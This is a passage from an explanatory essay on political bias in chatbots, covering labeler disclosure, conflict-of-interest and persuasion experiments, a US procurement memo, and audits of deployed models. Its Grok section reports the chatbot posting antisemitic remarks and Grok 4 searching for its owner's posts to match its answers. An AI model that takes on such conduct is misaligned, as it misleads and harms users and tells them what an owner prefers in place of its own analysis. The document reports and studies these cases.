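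Their list does not include political party or religion. A longer list might still miss the beliefs that affect ratings. Sap and colleagues found that labelers' specific beliefs about racism predicted their ratings better than their general political leaning did. For replies about wages, the most useful thing to list might be the labeler's opinion about wages.

In *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, Cambo (2022) summarizes a proposal he developed with Darren Gergle. They use "model positionality" to mean a statement of a model's position relative to the social, political and cultural setting in which people build and use it. This position can differ from the data scientist's because learning algorithms contain their own assumptions, which are not always clear.

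Cambo and Gergle ask for whom a model is accurate, as well as whether it is accurate. Because interviewing thousands of labelers is impractical, they infer labelers' perspectives from the labels. An "annotator fingerprint" records which items someone judged and how. A data scientist can make one for each labeler, for herself, for users and for the model, and then measure how similar they are. Grouping similar fingerprints reveals the main positions among the labelers. They demonstrated this on Wikipedia comments labeled by more than 3,000 people.

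Fingerprints might show that a chatbot agrees with 90 percent of one group's judgments about the minimum wage and 60 percent of another's. That would be more informative than a table of labelers' ages and nationalities, and no labeler would have to name a party. But it would not reveal a mistake that both groups share.

### What developers publish

OpenAI gave a partial description of this kind for InstructGPT in 2022. Nineteen of its roughly 40 labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of the respondents, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, and almost 90 percent had a university degree. The published results do not cover politics or religion. A user could learn from them that most respondents came from outside the United States, but not whether this affected a reply about the US minimum wage.

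Later documents disclose less. Chalkidis used ten questions to examine the published documents for six series of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers all said they wanted models to be helpful, harmless and truthful. They often left unclear who had chosen these aims, and they rarely explained which aim should take priority when two conflict. Most described how labelers gave feedback, for instance by comparing two replies, but they wrote little about how they selected and trained labelers or how labelers' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis left out the French company Mistral because its documents hardly discussed the subject.

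The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores developers on what they publish. The first edition, in 2023, included seven questions about data labor, such as where labelers live, who employs them, what they earn and what instructions they receive. The ten developers scored 17 percent of the available points on these questions. The 2025 edition revised the questions, and the average score across all subjects fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. A user could not learn which way the labelers lean even from a perfect score on the 2023 labor questions, because they were mainly about working conditions.

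Developers have become more open about their rules. In the constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be fair to people across the political spectrum and, by default, to keep its opinions to itself on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because of their values. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells models to take an objective point of view and not to pursue their own agenda. These published rules are close to Myrdal's value premises. A reader can object to a rule, or to where it places the line between disputed and settled questions, without knowing anything about its author.

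The constitution also names its main authors and describes what each contributed. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec describes its authors' politics, religion or nationality, so readers have little help in guessing what the authors overlooked.

Users also cannot tell from published rules how a chatbot will behave. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) examined the written instructions that developers and businesses give a model before a user's conversation begins. The 287 papers they reviewed made contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. In some studies the instructions reduced bias, while in others they introduced or amplified it. A reply can also reflect instructions from several companies, none of which can see the others' instructions. Most developers of the underlying models keep their instructions confidential and can change them at short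 notice. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on the text of these instructions may get a false sense of control.

### What US agencies ask vendors to disclose

The US government has made some disclosure a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry it out in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two principles.

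The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

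That exception makes disclosure an alternative to neutrality, much as Myrdal proposed. As worded, it would let a developer build in a partisan judgment if users could easily see it. Because of the word "intentionally," a lean that a model picked up from labelers who were trying to be fair would probably not violate this part of the principle, although any resulting factual errors could violate the first principle.

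Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, known risks and test results;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask what the vendor did in training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the model receives about incomplete or contradictory information, and how the vendor tested for bias. OMB's example of such a test is using pairs of political prompts. An agency can also ask what training took place outside the United States, in which country, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal government, which would include US state governments.

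Neither list covers the backgrounds of labelers or rule-writers. The question about foreign training comes closest, because it might lead a company to mention that it hired labelers in the Philippines. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. The vendor gives the listed information to the agency, so an ordinary user benefits only if the agency or vendor also publishes it.

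In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add its requirements to those contracts only where practicable. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB extends it.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Psychologists and economists have tested disclosure mainly with advisers who gain from misleading the people they advise. In the best-known experiment, students guessed how much money was in jars of coins (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives a detailed account.

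The 147 students took part as advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. In half of the cases where the adviser had this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

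| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and answer | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. The gap between their suggestions and the estimators' answers widened by only $2.47, which was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 per round, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for significance.

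When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, the estimators' average answer almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. This was a coincidence. People tended to underestimate how much the jars held, and the inflated advice pushed the average back up, while the errors on individual jars got larger.

The researchers proposed two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have given a warning, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

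A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same listener for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of about $204,000, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore developed their explanation further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). A later direct replication of the house-price experiment again found more biased advice with disclosure. It found little or no sign that listeners discounted the advice more or became less accurate, but in the combined data from the original and the replication, disclosure cost listeners money.

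In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Disclosure helped when listeners later learned how good the advice had been, when they could punish bad advisers, or when a professional norm told advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. For example, some advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value and gave a number outside it. A doctor with a consulting contract usually believes in the drug she prescribes, so there is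 no lie for her patient to identify.

A labeler who favors higher minimum wages resembles that doctor because she can sincerely believe that reply B is more accurate. Unlike paid advisers, though, labelers don't earn more when users believe them and never meet the users, so they have little reason to exaggerate after a disclosure. Moral licensing could instead affect the developer. A company that has announced that most of its labelers lean left might feel less obliged to recruit people with other views, though testing this would require a separate experiment.

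In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people can trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases when people can quietly leave. This side effect seems less likely with chatbots, since a user can close the window.

A more serious worry is that users will discount too little for a bias they know about. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The students first saw a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that it came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others read that it was random. These warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still shifted toward the figure. Learning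 who trained a chatbot may do just as little to keep users from anchoring on its figures.

### Users who know that a chatbot leans

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how a chatbot's undisclosed political lean affects users. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each participant acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, then asked the chatbot for advice.

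Participants moved toward the chatbot's political position even when it opposed their own. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as safety or equality. Replies A and B about the minimum wage differ in the same way.

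Just over half of the participants who used a biased chatbot recognized its bias, but their answers shifted about as much as those of participants who didn't. Participants who said they knew more than average about AI shifted somewhat less on a few measures. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest that education about AI may help, but they caution that this result is only a correlation in a small sample. The finding about recognition is also only a correlation, since the researchers asked about bias after the conversation, and people who had argued with the chatbot may have answered differently.

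*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested disclosure directly by telling users about a chatbot's political lean before they talked to it. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view over three rounds.

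Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and half of these also saw details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans in this last group read that he had given $200,000 to help reelect President Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund.

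Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 when participants had read about the data, and by 0.86, or 28 percent less than with no message, when they had also read about Altman. The share who gave up their belief entirely dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general warning had no measurable effect. People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

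People respond to a disclosed lean if it is specific and runs against their own side, but responding may not make them more accurate. If the economists are right about these six questions, the disclosure left people with more mistaken beliefs. It described ChatGPT's general tendency, and users applied it to replies that may not have leaned that way.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages about Altman used only true facts and authentic photographs, yet they led Republicans to see ChatGPT as left-leaning and Democrats to see it as right-leaning. A developer could similarly influence how users see its chatbot by choosing which facts to publish about its labelers.

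Two other papers compare kinds of warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. Nearly 98 percent of the participants who saw the label remembered it. According to the paper's title, disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before conversations with a chatbot that was trying to change people's minds, and one of its studies added an explanation of that chatbot's specific motives. The second paper's title reports a benefit, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's general message had none, perhaps because the two warnings differed in content.

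These experiments measured how far people resisted persuasion, which is desirable only when the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims, eight of them true, and a user has an 80 percent chance of accepting each. On average the user judges 6.8 claims correctly, accepting 6.4 true ones and rejecting 0.4 false ones. If a disclosure lowers acceptance of every claim to 60 percent, the average falls to 5.6. Lowering acceptance equally for all claims helps only if more than half of them are false. To test whether disclosure improves judgment, researchers would need to mix accurate and slanted replies and check whether users become more doubtful of the slanted ones.

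### Checklists, privacy and the source of a claim

One objection to describing trainers is that the description becomes a routine list of categories. In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Savolainen, Casey and colleagues make the related argument that researchers who write statements disclosing their positions are limited by those same positions. The fairness raters Arzberger and colleagues studied seem to have had this difficulty, since some chose a familiar label such as "gender" even when their explanation was about income.

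Conflict-of-interest forms are incomplete in a similar way. Cain and Banker's article ends by stating that they have no conflicts to disclose, and there is no reason to doubt this under the usual definition, which mainly concerns money. But Cain helped write the 2005 study that the article defends, and readers learn this from the text, not from the form.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a poor list is a reason to make a better one. A developer could ask labelers about the subject they are judging, publish the rules as Myrdal would have wished, and report how each group's ratings differed. This would take more work than a table of ages and nationalities, and it could still miss an assumption that everyone involved shared.

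Labelers' privacy is a harder problem. Each question in OpenAI's survey was answered by 18 or 19 people, so a figure of 5 percent represents one person. The published table has several such figures, including those for one Zimbabwean and one Uruguayan, whom a colleague might recognize. If the table had also given party and religion, it could have exposed beliefs that these people had never shared at work. European Union law gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious beliefs for reasons like this. Workers who depend on the job may also find it hard to refuse to answer.

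A developer can reduce the risk to labelers' privacy by making personal questions voluntary, combining small categories and publishing only totals. It can still keep the link between each labeler and their ratings inside the company, for instance to train a model with evaluation labels. But users then lose the detail that would matter most to them, because totals for the whole pool don't show who judged the replies about wages. With fingerprints, a developer doesn't have to ask labelers for their party or religion, but a pattern of judgments may reveal both.

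The last objection is that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who made it. A reply that misreports a study is wrong whether the labeler is a socialist or a libertarian, and a user who can check the study doesn't need to know which. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that people nevertheless judge advice by who gives it. Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest lost trust even when their advice was good and listeners had enough information to see that it was. They lost less trust when listeners learned that the conflict came from circumstances beyond the adviser's control.

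But users often ask a chatbot because they cannot check the answer themselves, and then the chatbot's answer is evidence, as the programmers' word was in Yudkowsky's design. Suppose a user thinks a claim about wages has a 50 percent chance of being true, and the chatbot would affirm it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. If the chatbot affirms the claim, the user's confidence should rise to 80 percent. If the user learns that the claim suits the chatbot's lean, and that the chatbot affirms 40 percent of the false claims that do, the figure should be about 67 percent. The user now gives the chatbot's word less weight but has not concluded that the claim is false.

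By the same reasoning, a claim that goes against the chatbot's lean can deserve more confidence than usual. Sah and Feiler found that when advisers recommended something against their own interests, disclosure also had a trust-raising effect that competed with the penalty.

In the Forum AI article *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the political economist Andy Hall argues that independent experts, rather than AI companies or the government, should judge whether a chatbot is fair. According to a note at the end, he advises Forum AI, which is building such a service. This disclosure gives readers good reason to look harder at his claim that companies and governments cannot do the job. It does not affect the soundness of his other argument, that an answer is not accurate just because it takes the reader's side.

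The calculation above also shows that a useful disclosure would tell users how often the chatbot affirms false claims on each side of the dispute. Users can't learn this from any description of the labelers. The developer would have to measure it by testing the finished chatbot on questions whose answers are known.

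## Audits and incidents in deployed chatbots

Auditors who test a finished chatbot measure the combined effect of everything that shapes its replies. A reply about the minimum wage, for example, may reflect the chatbot's training, its instructions for that conversation, or web pages it has just looked up. Auditors can narrow down where a lean comes from by comparing chatbots from different makers, or one chatbot before and after a change.

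### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the findings, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

Models often answer direct political questions differently when the wording changes, so the researchers studied how models described public figures instead of asking for their opinions. They first made a request an ordinary user might make, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description as neutral. The researchers repeated this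 for 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

They also gave the figures 61 kinds of tag, such as favoring or opposing the European Union. The average ratings for each tag together formed a political profile of each model in each language. A single dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation among these profiles.

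The models' ratings of people varied with the language of the request. In English, French and Spanish, the models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Russian, the ratings were more critical of the West, and in Chinese they were more favorable to China.

Ratings also varied with the maker's region. Western models rated advocates of minority groups and human rights more favorably than other models did, and models from Arab countries rated them less favorably. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Most of the people the Chinese models rated much higher were Soviet, North Korean, Russian or Chinese leaders.

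Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more favorable ratings to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favored those who stressed national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's favored supporters of central planning, while Alibaba's favored advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wants to compete abroad.

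Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm accounts of a politician and still give different ratings. The list of figures also overrepresents the West, especially the United States. A description of a politician can be warm without containing an error. Buyl and colleagues decline to call the differences biases because they think any definition of neutrality reflects a culture and an ideology.

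### Why a match does not identify a cause

The study's title suggests that models take their ideology from their creators. Models from different regions gave different ratings even in the same language, and Buyl and colleagues infer that both developers' design choices and the language of the training text matter. But those choices include which texts to pretrain on. A Chinese developer may use more Chinese text, hire Chinese labelers, write rules for Chinese customers and follow Chinese law. Any of these could make its model more favorable to Chinese leaders, and only some involve a trainer's opinion. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the cause, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

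The American results also fit poorly with the idea that a model adopts the politics of the person who runs the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's Grok, while Meta's resembled Google's. Yet xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported Donald Trump in 2024, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had given money to reelect Joe Biden.

A better test compares a model before and after its developer trains it to be a chatbot. Bladon and Bent (2026) ran this test on seven small open models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. The developers had released two versions of each model: a base version, which had only been through pretraining, and a chat version, which had also been through post-training, which covers fine-tuning, ratings and reinforcement learning.

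The researchers described disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They asked models which side had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably, and repeated the questions with the countries' roles swapped. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answer when the question was reversed. The scores below are logarithms of odds. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the model favors China by about 2.7 to 1.

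| Chinese developer and model | Base model | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

According to Bladon and Bent, Alibaba pretrained Qwen mainly on Chinese-language text, yet the base model showed no clear preference, while the chat version favored China by about 18 to 1. Models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral all moved against China during post-training.

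Six of the seven models moved in the direction the researchers expected from their makers' locations, but if each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. A test that also used the size of the shifts was statistically significant, and Qwen's shift was by far the largest. Some measurements were weak because Zhipu's base model behaved as if it had already received some chat training, and Mistral's models put little probability on either permitted answer in English. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not bring out.

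Even for Qwen, the experiment shows which stage of training introduced the bias, but not who or what caused it. The title attributes the bias to "the humans", but a labeler's patriotism is only one of several possible causes. Post-training can also include text written by other models, and a company may choose its examples to satisfy a government.

Other researchers put more weight on the training text. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models competing American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of historical events and found that the models favored particular national accounts. Simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect. The researchers connect these leanings with training data that come mostly from the West, even for models built in China and Russia, on the project's web page at AIRI, a research institute where several of them work.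 *State Media Influences LLM Responses* describes another route, in which government propaganda enters a model's training text without the developer deciding to favor that government.

These findings are compatible with Bladon and Bent's. Post-training may determine whether the chatbot writes more like a Chinese newspaper or an American one by default. In that case, the chatbot would learn both slants from its pretraining text, and its trainers would select which one it shows.

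### Grok from May 2025 to October 2026

With most chatbots, outsiders have to guess how a trainer's views might have affected the answers. Grok is different because Musk has publicly complained about its answers and promised to change them. He has said he wants it to be a "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

In May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory, into replies on Musk's social network X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

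Early in July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* noted that the company might also have made unpublished changes. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI gave a fuller explanation that Friday, in an apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions one at a time and traced the behavior to a few lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said these lines had led Grok to repeat hateful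 views already in a conversation.

xAI launched Grok 4 a day after the antisemitic posts, as CBS News reported. On July 11 the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. As Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*, the model's visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration. The behavior was not consistent, since another user's Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and wrote a long comparison.

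According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), by July 13 xAI had added a note to Grok's prompt saying that looking up Musk's views was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and that the company was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later, xAI explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, had reasoned that an AI has no opinion and had searched for the views of xAI or Musk to agree with them. The company told the model to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

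That same month, Musk objected when Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. He wrote, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day, a new version gave the answer as low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the research institute Brookings, recounts the exchange and a comparison by *The New York Times* of Grok's May and July versions. The July version's answers were further right on more than half of the newspaper's questions.

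In February 2026, Musk promoted the next version of Grok as an alternative to "woke and sanctimonious" rivals, according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026). He posted screenshots of chatbots answering whether America is on stolen land. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Gemini said the answer was complex, and Grok said no. Musk praised Grok for not equivocating. A direct answer can still be wrong, and this question mixes facts about treaties and conquest with a judgment about what counts as theft.

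In the latest audit, from October 2026, Convovo worked with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University to ask chatbots for recommendations in nearly 500 election contests. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. Grok relied partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its search results seem to have strongly influenced its recommendations. Because choosing a candidate is mainly a question of values, the 92 percent figure measures political lean, not error rate.

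### What Grok's published instructions left out

xAI's published prompts let outsiders check some of its claims. Willison could see that Grok 4's prompt said nothing about consulting Musk. It told the model to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and it allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. A reader of the prompt alone would not have predicted the searches for Musk's posts. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that it treated his opinions as relevant to its own. xAI's later explanation was similar.

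xAI's public record on Grok also had gaps. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a line about offending politically correct people, but that this line did not appear in the history of published prompts. xAI published the prompts by hand, and he recommended automating this. The 2026 election study found that some of Grok's queries contained additional instructions that users could not see. As of July 2025, xAI had also not published system cards for its models, and users could not learn from the published prompts who had rated Grok's answers.

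These searches also suggest a problem with the proposal to tell a model about its trainers. Evaluation labels are meant to help a model discount a trainer's bias, but Grok 4 apparently used information about its owner as a guide to what it should say. A model might use a label such as "this evaluator favors higher minimum wages" the same way unless training also teaches it to discount that preference.

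Outsiders can sometimes detect a hidden change from a chatbot's answers. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tests a method that asks the same open questions many times on two dates. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the lists for each date. It then shuffles the answers between the two dates to estimate how far apart the averages would be by chance. If the real gap is unusually large, something has probably changed.

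Kröger and Barkett simulated such changes by altering a model's system prompt. Some altered prompts made the model a believing Christian, for example, and others had it sympathize with a conspiracy theory without mentioning the theory. The method correctly classified 95 to 98 percent of the religious cases, 98 to 100 percent of the political ones, and all 50 cases based on Grok 4's real prompt. An auditor would still have to read the answers to find out whether they had become more or less accurate. If a chatbot has leaned the same way since its release, the method has no earlier answers to compare.

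### Political quizzes and users' perceptions

Brookings tested seven chatbots in late 2025 with two quizzes designed for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic and a social scale. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and sorts respondents into political types. The researchers asked each question in three new conversations and used the most common answer.

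The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, as they had in a 2024 analysis by David Rozado. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but was still classified as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Changing some of a chatbot's political answers evidently does not give it a consistent ideology. Gemini refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused repeatedly, although the previous Claude version had usually answered. Refusing keeps a lean from showing in the score, but the model may still lean when a user asks for help with an essay on taxes.

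Two of the chatbots came from conservative social networks. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and sometimes jumbled the words. Truth Social's Truth Search cited conservative outlets, often on unrelated subjects, but scored as liberal on both quizzes, so a user cannot judge a chatbot's lean from its citations alone. Grok's election recommendations, by contrast, seem to have depended on what it found online.

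Brookings calls the quizzes imperfect because they simplify people's views and cannot capture long conversations. They also force a choice that a good answer might avoid. A chatbot that would otherwise report mixed evidence on the minimum wage has to choose "agree" or "disagree".

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall instead measured how users perceive chatbots' replies, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). Hall is the political economist from the last section who advises Forum AI. More than 10,000 Americans judged replies by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Google's models seemed the least slanted to users. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users perceived less slant.

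Agreement between the parties makes it less likely that the perceived lean is only a Republican complaint, but it does not show that the replies are inaccurate. Of the measures in this section, these ratings come closest to Stray's maximum equal approval.

All these scores come from models that companies have since updated or replaced, so they are not a reliable guide to chatbots in late 2026.

### Developers that choose their own scale

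OpenAI argues that quizzes rarely resemble what people ask a chatbot, and it built its own test of about 500 prompts. It wrote each question in five versions, ranging from one with a liberal slant to one with a conservative slant. A language model then checked the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
- stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
- covering the sides unequally;
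- refusing to answer without good reason.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses in real use show detectable political bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses concern politics. If 1 percent do, 0.01 percent of all responses could be as much as 1 percent of the political ones. The figure also depends on what OpenAI's grading model can detect.

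In NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, the teacher and blogger Peter Greene objects that slanting a question changes what is being asked, so the slanted version may deserve a different answer. He also rejects the assumption that covering both sides is unbiased, arguing that nobody needs both sides of Holocaust denial. OpenAI could reply that its Model Spec asks for objectivity, not equal space. But someone still has to decide which disputes deserve two sides, and OpenAI does so in this test.

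Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 89. Grok scored slightly above Claude for even-handedness in the same year that Brookings found Grok had moved right on the Political Compass. Both results can be correct, because a chatbot can help both sides equally with their essays and still give conservative answers when asked for its own view.

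Brookings criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on their own evaluations. It says outsiders cannot tell whether the two tests measure the same kind of bias, whether a developer could train a model to pass them, or whether anyone independent has checked them. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat its test, but that does not make its definition of fairness right. Musk applies a different standard in his screenshots. A reply that calls the stolen-land question complex might do well on OpenAI's test for covering the sides equally, but Musk treats it as equivocation.

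A shared standard would make the scores comparable. But developers might then train for that standard, and any bias it doesn't cover would go unmeasured in every chatbot.

### Questionnaires before and after a long dialogue

Political tests may also miss broader assumptions that affect a chatbot's answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two psychological surveys to eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. One survey has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality, God and justice, with 119 possible positions.

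The eight models were unanimous in every repetition on 53 of the 119 positions. For instance, all described the social and political order as unjust and favored living in harmony with nature. They differed over whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3, endorsed collectivism. This matches a common view of their makers' culture but could also come from their training text.

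Each model answered the surveys ten times, starting fresh each time. On the longer survey, two runs of the same model differed on 13 percent of the questions on average, and runs of two different models differed on 22 percent. Variation between runs could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with its runs differing on 5 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek was the least consistent, at 21 percent. On the shorter survey, rewording every statement hardly changed the scores.

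The answers were less stable after a conversation. The researchers had two copies of a model exchange 60 messages on any subject, then gave the surveys with the dialogue still in the model's context. They tested six of the eight models this way, excluding Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterward, the models on average described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive. They also more often agreed that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious. Part of the shift came from the instructions that opened the dialogue, but the dialogue itself changed more positions.

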